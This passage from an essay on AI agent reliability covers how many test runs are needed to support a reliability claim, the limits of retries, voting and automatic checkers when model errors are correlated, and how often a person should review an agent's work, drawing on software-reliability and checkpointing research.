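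Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if observers have no prior opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for t hours without failure, they should expect only even odds that it will run another t hours without failure. A similar calculation for agents gives about even odds that 299 successes in a row will be followed by another 299.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the zero-failure formula to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to be test-driven to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than that would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

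Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take far longer, because the cars would have to drive until about 96 deaths occurred. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By the same formula, measuring a 1 percent failure rate to within 20 percent would take about 9,600 independent runs.

These results don't rule out testing for 99 percent reliability. An agent that fails 1 percent of its one-hour tasks has a failure rate a hundred million times that of the flight software in Butler and Finelli's example. Agents can also make many runs in parallel and often work faster than people. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability can be measured in systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Testing would take 16 days for a system that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each input.

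They add that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. Checking could be the most time-consuming part of testing agents. If a person needs half an hour to check each run, 299 runs take about 150 hours and 2,995 take about 1,500.

### Records from actual use

Products already in use can supply far more evidence than a test fleet. On a system-safety mailing list, a critic asked why Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a vehicle is safe enough to release. A large fleet accumulates those miles only after release, when an unsafe design can already hurt people.

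The same trade-off applies to agents. A company can reasonably collect evidence from live work if mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. If failures would be more serious, it could roll the agent out in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this approach for cars, with the fleet growing in controlled steps as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

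Live records also reflect the mix of tasks that people actually use a system for. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Xingyu Zhao (2026) argues that a reliability claim must state who will use a system and for what. Benchmarks are often a poor sample of ordinary use because they are weighted toward difficult tasks, which expose weaknesses. On two reading-comprehension tests that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 and 55.2 percent. If 80 percent of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, GPT-4o would succeed about 84 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 62 percent.

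Xingyu Zhao gives the example of a company that would accept a customer-support system only if it could say with 95 percent confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations about billing disputes. By the zero-failure rule, this takes 119 randomly chosen conversations about real disputes, none with a serious failure. If all 119 came from customers affected by the same billing error, they would provide only as much evidence as a much smaller random sample.

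Salako and Muhammad examined cases where outcomes may depend on each other. In their example, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. When they dropped that assumption, a longer record without failures at first raised confidence but eventually lowered it, because a very long streak might come from a spell of easy conditions. Their method finds the worst case consistent with the evidence, so it exaggerates the danger for a typical system. Still, a month of routine requests is weak evidence of how an agent will handle an unusual one.

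Live records have another weakness: silent failures look like successes until somebody checks the work.

### Prior evidence

Knowledge from before the test can reduce the number of runs needed. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that requires only a partial statement, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the least favorable one.

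Applied to agents, their formula gives these illustrative numbers. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95 percent sure that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time:

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed to well below the usual 299, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars, the prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the vehicle. Prior confidence is harder to justify for a language model. Results on a different benchmark count as evidence only if success there predicts success on the tasks being assessed.

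The stricter the target, the more the conclusion depends on prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe before the test begins that the system can meet the million-hour target. For a 99 percent target, a few hundred runs can still provide much of the evidence.

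### Tests that stop early

A sequential test updates its result after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The standard version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates and stops when the evidence favoring one over the other reaches a preset limit.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses this test to check whether an agent still succeeds 90 percent of the time or has fallen to 80 percent. It reports an average of about 52 runs if the rate is still 90 percent and 34 if it has fallen. Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the second figure looks too low. By either estimate, the test needs only about half as many runs as a fixed-length test, which takes about 100.

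Sequential tests save the most runs when an agent is unreliable. One such test could decide between success rates of 99.9 and 99 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. An agent with no failures would need 326 runs to pass, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule, and each failure would add about 255 runs. But two early failures would end the test, so an agent with a 95 percent success rate would usually fail it after about 40 runs.

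Testers can't get the same benefit by watching an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a standard confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 runs and, after one failure, extends the test to 473. An agent with exactly 99 percent success would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and further extensions would raise that figure. The paper recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops.

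*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, so the conclusion depends only on the prior beliefs and the results, whatever the reason for stopping. The method still assumes that the model doesn't change during the test and that tasks come in random order. A team that ran its easiest tasks first could stop before reaching the harder ones and badly overestimate the model's reliability.

### Evidence after a change

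A record of 299 successes applies only to the version of the agent that was tested and the mix of tasks it was given. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. For a language model, the version includes more than the model itself. Xingyu Zhao writes that the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing can all change its behavior, and cites a study that found large differences between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart.

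An update meant to fix a fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only way to rule out a large drop seems to be to run the new version for a long time.

Evidence from before a change can keep some of its value if there is good reason to think the change made failures no more likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

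This case is favorable because the car stays the same and the conditions probably get easier. A new kind of task may be much harder for an agent than the old ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, were far better at checking training runs than at writing inference code, so a good record at checking runs would have been weak evidence that they could write the code reliably.

After a model update, a team can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same tasks. The comparison is fairly precise because repeated runs of a task usually end the same way. For the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the difference in success rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 512 runs of each version. That is enough to detect a large drop, but a fall from 99 to 98 percent is much harder to detect. If the runs are independent and the team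 accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would need about 1,800 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall.

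## Can retries, votes and automatic checks close the gap?

Retries, votes and automatic checks can close much of the gap between median and high reliability, but only if an agent's failures are random and something can reliably tell good work from bad. Suppose every run has the same independent chance of success and a perfect check picks out the good ones. An agent that succeeds in 60 percent of runs will then succeed at least once in five tries 99 percent of the time, so its 99% horizon with five tries is the same as its 60% horizon with one. On the logistic curve used earlier for an agent with a 12-hour median horizon, that raises the 99% horizon from 20 seconds to about six hours. Real agents gain far less, because they often fail the same tasks every time and because checks let some bad work through.

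### Retrying until a check passes

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the same formula for two agents working in parallel, where the workflow succeeds if either one is right. The formula only gives the chance that a right answer is among the attempts, so a system still needs a way to identify it.

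An agent that always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third and has an even chance on the rest would complete only 66 percent within five tries, and 67 percent with unlimited tries. GPT-5 roughly fit this pattern in METR's tests. The agent in ORAgentBench had a 40 percent success rate on easy tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once in three tries on 78 percent of them, but it did so on only 56 percent.

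Retrying also works only if a failed run does no lasting damage. An agent can write a data-conversion script again from the same input files, but if it retries a customer's refund, it may pay the customer twice.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

An automatic check has its own error rate. If it rejects good work, the agent needs more tries. If it accepts bad work, the process stops with a wrong answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of wrong ones. However many tries the agent gets, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

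p / (p + (1 − p)f)

These ceilings follow from the formula:

| Agent's success rate per run | Checker accepts 30% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 77% | 91% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 97% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

To reach a 99 percent success rate, an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time needs a checker that lets through no more than about 1 percent of wrong answers. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs a checker about nine times as strict.

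When tasks differ in difficulty, more retries can make the results worse. The next table applies a checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers to the agent that always, never or sometimes completes a third of its tasks each:

| Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

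Going from five tries to twenty adds less than one percentage point of right answers and almost 16 points of wrong ones. On tasks the agent can't do, each extra try is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. Limiting the agent to a few tries before a person or a better agent takes over avoids most of these extra wrong answers.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect in short programming exercises. The researchers had models write at least 200 programs for each exercise in one benchmark, kept those that passed its standard tests, and ran these against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

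The researchers then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of tries was often five or fewer, even when tries cost nothing. If the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

Most of the wrong acceptances came from a subset of exercises with poor tests, so a checker's mistakes are no more random than an agent's. For example, a test suite that never includes an empty file will miss every crash that an empty file causes. Stroebl and colleagues contrast such tests with proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal mathematical proof and do not accept wrong proofs.

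### Majority voting

Voting needs no separate checker. An agent does the task several times, and the most common answer wins. With three independent runs, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

Majority voting can correct random failures, but not failures that the agent repeats on every run. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of runs and all its failures are random, a majority vote over three runs succeeds 97 percent of the time. An agent that always fails the same 5 percent of tasks in the same way, and otherwise fails at random, can also have a single-run success rate of 90 percent. For that agent, three votes give 94 percent, and no number of votes can give more than 95 percent.

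Voting lowers the success rate on tasks where the agent usually gives the same wrong answer. At a 40 percent success rate, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the vote is no better than a single run, so voting does not help the agent with three equal groups of tasks.

Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so a simple vote finds few matching answers to count. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples added only 2 percentage points on a set of programming exercises and half a point on a test of function calls.

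### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams of software engineers write several programs from the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. This kind of voting works best if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

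Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make the same mistakes.

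*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

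Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three failed on 131. But one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. An entry test of 1,000 inputs instead of 200 would almost certainly have caught this program, but unlike voting, such a test requires known right answers.

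Voting also brought only a modest gain in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which covers 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

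### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although their makers had disclosed no direct connection.

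On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not identify which one.

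Adding voters helps less than it seems because the models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits the score of any method that picks one of the models' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) put this share at 5.2 percent for 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8 percent. In other tests, the share was 7.9 percent for code and 12.7 percent for science questions without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems that every model missed, and some of these may appear unsolved only because the answer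 key is wrong.

Even getting close to the limit is hard. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent, and picking a right answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7 percent. Chen tried four methods of predicting which model to trust on each question, and none made up more than a tenth of that difference.

Shared mistakes matter just as much when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept:

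e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims will get past both. That share rises to 3.3 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2 percent if the correlation is 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages across pairs of open-weight models, one for pairs from the same family and the other for pairs from different families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted by only 0.9 percentage points, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activations, the share rose slightly. A team choosing a model as a checker should therefore consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

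Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. If both models accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", both are wrong about one of the statements. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, a checker who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish them from two models that are both right.

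### Splitting a task into small steps

Retrying a long task from the beginning is inefficient. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 runs. With a perfect check after every step, it would repeat only the failed steps and finish in about 1,010 steps.

Voting can replace the check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the system keeps asking a model for the next step until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability:

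1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A small increase in k makes a large difference. With 99 percent accuracy per answer, the formula gives these chances of completing every step:

| Lead required | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 37% | about 0% |
| 2 votes | 99.0% | about 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a system called MAKER. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks, one disk at a time, between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

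Each call to OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. An answer needed a lead of three votes to win. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

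The run took at least three model calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. According to the paper's formulas, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead in votes rises very slowly. A small, cheap model was also better value, since voting made up for its errors.

One perfect run is better evidence of how reliable each step is than of how reliably the system completes the whole task. If errors on different moves are independent, the run shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three voted moves in a million go wrong. But at three in a million, the system would complete the full puzzle only about 5 percent of the time.

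The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew all the steps in advance and gave the model the strategy. A short prompt holds everything the model needs, and the program that counts the votes can compare answers exactly. By contrast, an agent repairing a large piece of software has to work out what the steps are, and two different next steps may both be reasonable. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that which important problems can be broken down this way is an open question.

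The model's errors were also spread fairly evenly across the puzzle's moves. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. The full run had a few harder moves, including one that took 18 rounds of voting, but none that the model consistently got wrong.

The method fails when a task has such steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places on a line. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Solving the puzzle one move at a time failed beyond 143 moves, far fewer than the million steps in MAKER.

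Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve 195-move puzzles by having it plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. Planning ahead helps because a bad move often leads to a visible contradiction later. Different models also struggled with different moves, so a mixture of models might help more on these puzzles than on the question sets above.

Votes on the next step split more often in ordinary agent work than in the Tower of Hanoi. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied step-by-step voting to agents that carry out tasks on websites. The votes were nearly unanimous on about 42 percent of steps, where more votes would have added little. They were widely split on about 49 percent, although some of the competing actions may have been equally good. The paper recommends using extra computation only when votes are split. In one example, an additional model call overrode a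 near-unanimous vote and caused the task to fail.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a much more optimistic argument about business tasks. It assumes that separate calls to a model fail independently and that wrong answers rarely match. Under those assumptions, five calls that are each wrong 5 percent of the time produce a wrong majority about once in 860 steps. The results on code and on Colombian law contradict both assumptions, so a company that relied on this figure could have far more failures than it expected.

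### Cheap checks and work that is hard to verify

A team can test the agent, its retries and its checker as one system, which avoids assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail. For a 99 percent target, the team can run the whole system on 299 varied tasks. If every final result is right, the team has evidence that the system meets the target, even if its parts tend to fail together.

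An agent with a 50 percent success rate is very useful when its work can be checked quickly and accurately. On tasks where its failures are random, it needs two runs on average to succeed, and the user sees only the successful one. Even an agent that proves a theorem once in a hundred tries can be worth running, because a proof checker rejects the other 99. If an agent with that success rate were instead checked by tests that accepted 1 percent of wrong answers, about half of the answers that passed would be wrong.

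Often no program can recognise a good research plan or business strategy. A person can, but checking may take nearly as long as doing the work. Another model is cheaper, but it may accept many wrong answers, including those where it makes the same mistake as the agent. If it accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, an agent with a 50 percent success rate can't get above 77 percent, however often it retries. On such work, higher reliability has to come mostly from agents that are right more often on the first try. Their reliability is also harder to measure, because somebody has to judge those 299 results correctly.

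## How often should a person check an agent's work?

If a check takes 15 minutes, a person supervising an agent with a 12-hour median horizon loses the least time by checking every two to three hours. Keeping the chance of a failure between checks below 1 percent would require a check about every ten minutes. Both intervals are illustrative and assume a constant hazard rate. They are measured by how long a human would need to do the same work, so the actual time between checks would be shorter.

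### Balancing checks against lost work

The theory comes from computing centers. A long computation can lose days of work if the machine crashes, so programs periodically save their state at checkpoints and restart from the last one. Saving takes time, but the longer a program goes between checkpoints, the more work it may have to redo after a crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) works out how often programs should save.

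Say a check takes time C, failures come every M hours on average, and the agent works for T hours between checks. Each hour of work then needs C/T hours of checking. It also carries a chance of failure of about 1/M, and a failure destroys half an interval on average, because it is about as likely to come early in the interval as late. The time lost per hour of work is roughly:

C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

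T = √(2CM)

Young assumed that somebody notices a failure as soon as it happens. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied silent errors, such as a flipped bit in memory that corrupts a result without stopping the program. If the program verifies its data only at the end of each interval, nobody knows when the error occurred, so the program has to redo the whole interval. The second part of the sum becomes T/M, and the best interval shrinks to:

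T = √(CM)

An agent with a constant failure rate and a 12-hour half-life fails on average once every 17.3 hours or so (12/ln 2). If each check takes 15 minutes, the best interval between checks is 2.9 hours when failures are obvious as they happen and 2.1 hours when only a check reveals them.

Young's example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours, slightly more often than this agent, and took 15 seconds to save its state. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. The agent's interval is about eight times as long, mainly because a person needs 15 minutes to check its work, compared with the 15 seconds the computer needed to save its state.

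Agents fail in both ways. Failures that are immediately obvious, such as a crashed tool, hardly need a person's checks, because software can save every version of the agent's work automatically. If each save takes one second, the formula gives a save every six minutes.

In *Mathematical Theory of Reliability* (1965), Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan studied an intermediate case, in which equipment such as a standby generator can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. They weighed the cost of inspections against the cost of each hour a failure went undetected. Work done before the failure is not lost, so with a constant hazard the best interval is again close to √(2CM). A reviewer who can trace an error to the step where it began, and keep everything before that step, can therefore check every 2.9 hours even though the failures are silent.

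The exact interval matters little. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined Young's formula to allow for several failures in one interval, which changes 2.9 hours to 2.8. In Daly's simulations, with checkpoints that took five minutes, the simple theory worked well when failures came a day apart and broke down when they came every 15 minutes. For the agent with silent failures, the total time lost changes slowly around the best interval:

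| Work between checks | Chance of a failure between checks | Extra time for checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | 152% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 32% |
| 2.1 hours | 11% | 26% |
| 4 hours | 21% | 34% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 104% |

The extra time is measured as a share of the useful work, and it includes intervals that fail again when the agent redoes them. Checking every one to four hours is nearly as good as checking at the best interval.

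Because the best time between checks grows with the square root of the agent's median horizon, it is also less uncertain than the horizon itself. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the median horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range, but the best time between checks ranges only from 1.4 to 4.9 hours.

### Checking to limit risk

With a check every two hours, about one interval in nine contains a failure. Reducing that to one in a hundred requires an interval of M × −ln(0.99), or 10.4 minutes. This formula doesn't account for the time each check takes. A 12-hour task would need 69 checks, which would take 17 hours of a person's time, while a skilled person could do the whole task alone in 12 hours.

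The two aims give such different answers because the square-root rule counts a failure only as work to redo, and redoing two hours of an agent's work is a small loss. The 1 percent rule suits work where bad output, such as wrong prices on a live website, does damage until someone notices it. Checking every ten minutes would minimize the total loss only if each hour of a spoiled interval did about 140 times as much harm as having to redo it.

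More frequent checks don't make the agent fail less often. It still has an even chance of failing during a 12-hour task. Checking every ten minutes only limits how long each failure lasts, and does nothing about damage that happens at once, such as an email to the wrong client. Similarly, Daly found that the time a computer program needs to restart after a crash doesn't affect the best interval between saves, because the program must restart after every crash, however often it saves. Only approval before an action can prevent immediate damage.

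Saving more often can increase risk. Aupy and colleagues modeled a supercomputer that keeps only its last three checkpoints. If an error is detected late, all three may contain it, and the program has to start over. When saving and restoring took ten minutes, saving about every 100 minutes wasted the least time, and the chance of having to start over during ten days of work was 1 in 2,617. When saving and restoring took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes, so the three checkpoints covered a much shorter period and the chance rose to 1 in 2. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, but the share of time wasted rose from under 10 percent to 15 percent. A team whose agent saves its work every few minutes should therefore keep old versions for much longer than it expects errors to stay hidden.

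### When the assumptions are wrong

Young admitted that failures cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The same can happen after someone corrects an agent, which is a reason to check its work again soon afterwards.

Equal spacing is best only if the hazard is constant. If it falls during a run, the early checks should be closer together, and if it rises, the late ones should be. The table gives approximate times for three hypothetical agents, each with a 12-hour median horizon, silent failures and 15-minute checks:

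| Check | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 h 24 min | 2 h 5 min | 3 h 43 min |
| Second | 3 h 19 min | 4 h 10 min | 5 h 59 min |
| Third | 5 h 31 min | 6 h 14 min | 7 h 55 min |
| Fourth | 7 h 54 min | 8 h 19 min | 9 h 39 min |
| Fifth | 10 h 27 min | 10 h 24 min | 11 h 16 min |

All three schedules have five checks in twelve hours, so the shape of the hazard affects when to check much more than how often. Ord's figure of 0.6 is for results across tasks, and Zhao's estimate of 1.9 is for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither is firm evidence of how risk changes within a run, so they don't settle which schedule is right.

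A quick early check may be worthwhile however the hazard rate changes during a run. Reading an agent's plan might take two minutes, and a misread instruction can spoil all the work that follows. If catching a misreading saves two hours of work, the check saves time on average as long as more than one run in sixty starts with a misreading.

The formulas also assume that a check finds every failure. Suppose instead that each check finds half of the failures present, including half of those that earlier checks missed. A failure then spoils two intervals of work on average, and the best interval between checks falls from 2.1 hours to 1.5. About 8 percent of finished tasks would still contain an undetected failure. If each check found 90 percent of failures, about 1 percent would. But if a reviewer misses a failure because they don't know what to look for, further checks by the same person won't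 help.

A check doesn't always take 15 minutes, either, because a reviewer has more to read after a longer interval. Suppose the reviewer needs five minutes to get back into the work, plus reading time in proportion to what the agent has done. The total reading time is the same however often the reviewer checks, so only the five minutes affect the best interval, which drops to about 70 minutes. Anything that helps reviewers get back into the work faster, such as a good summary of changes, therefore reduces the time frequent checks take.

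Converting human time into running time changes the answer again. Suppose the agent works four times as fast as a person. It then fails after an average of 4.3 hours of running time, in which it does 17.3 hours' worth of human work, while a check still takes a person 15 minutes. The best interval between checks for silent failures is about an hour of running time, in which the agent does about four hours' worth of human work. A supervisor who read "2.1 hours" as running time would let the agent do more than eight hours' worth between checks, with a 38 percent chance of failure.

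These calculations also assume that an hour of the agent's time is worth as much as an hour of the person's. If the person's time is worth ten times as much and nobody is in a hurry, the best interval between checks rises to a little over two hours of the agent's running time, or about nine hours' worth of human work. For many tasks, it is then best to let the agent finish and check only the result, provided that a failure wastes only the agent's time.

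### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how long its turns last. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

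These are running times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's horizons. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but many turns are short because the request was small.

People change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may take every action without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
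| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The data fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. The higher approval figure comes from people who reached 750 sessions, so it only covers those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

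Interruptions provide little information about silent failures, because people interrupt when they notice something. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People seem to supervise other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models less on complex tasks, where more supervision might be useful. A person appeared to take part in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the Claude model that classified the records sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical on tasks with many steps, but agents also fail most on those tasks.

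In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The analysis doesn't show how much of that time they spent reading the agent's work.

Human developers review Google's AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Neither percentage measures how much work people did. A change would count towards the 88 percent whether a developer typed one correction or rewrote half of it.

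Counts of interventions have the same weakness because, as the METR researcher warned, rarer interventions may each take more work. From August to December 2025, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. If each remaining intervention took 64 percent longer, people would have spent as much time intervening per session as before.

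Under the checking formulas, if an agent's time to failure doubles but each check also takes twice as long, the best interval between checks doubles and the share of time lost stays the same. METR's researcher wants to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, to find out how much work agents save. This would require screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools.

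### Attention

Scheduled checks help only if the person doing them stays alert. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

Reviewers who almost never find a problem tend to expect none and read less carefully, and this gets worse as agents improve. With a 12-hour median horizon and a check at the best interval, a reviewer finds a failure about once in nine checks. At the ten-minute interval that the 1 percent rule gives for the same agent, the reviewer would find nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 checks. With a 120-hour horizon, the best interval is about three times as long, and the reviewer finds a failure only once in 27 checks.

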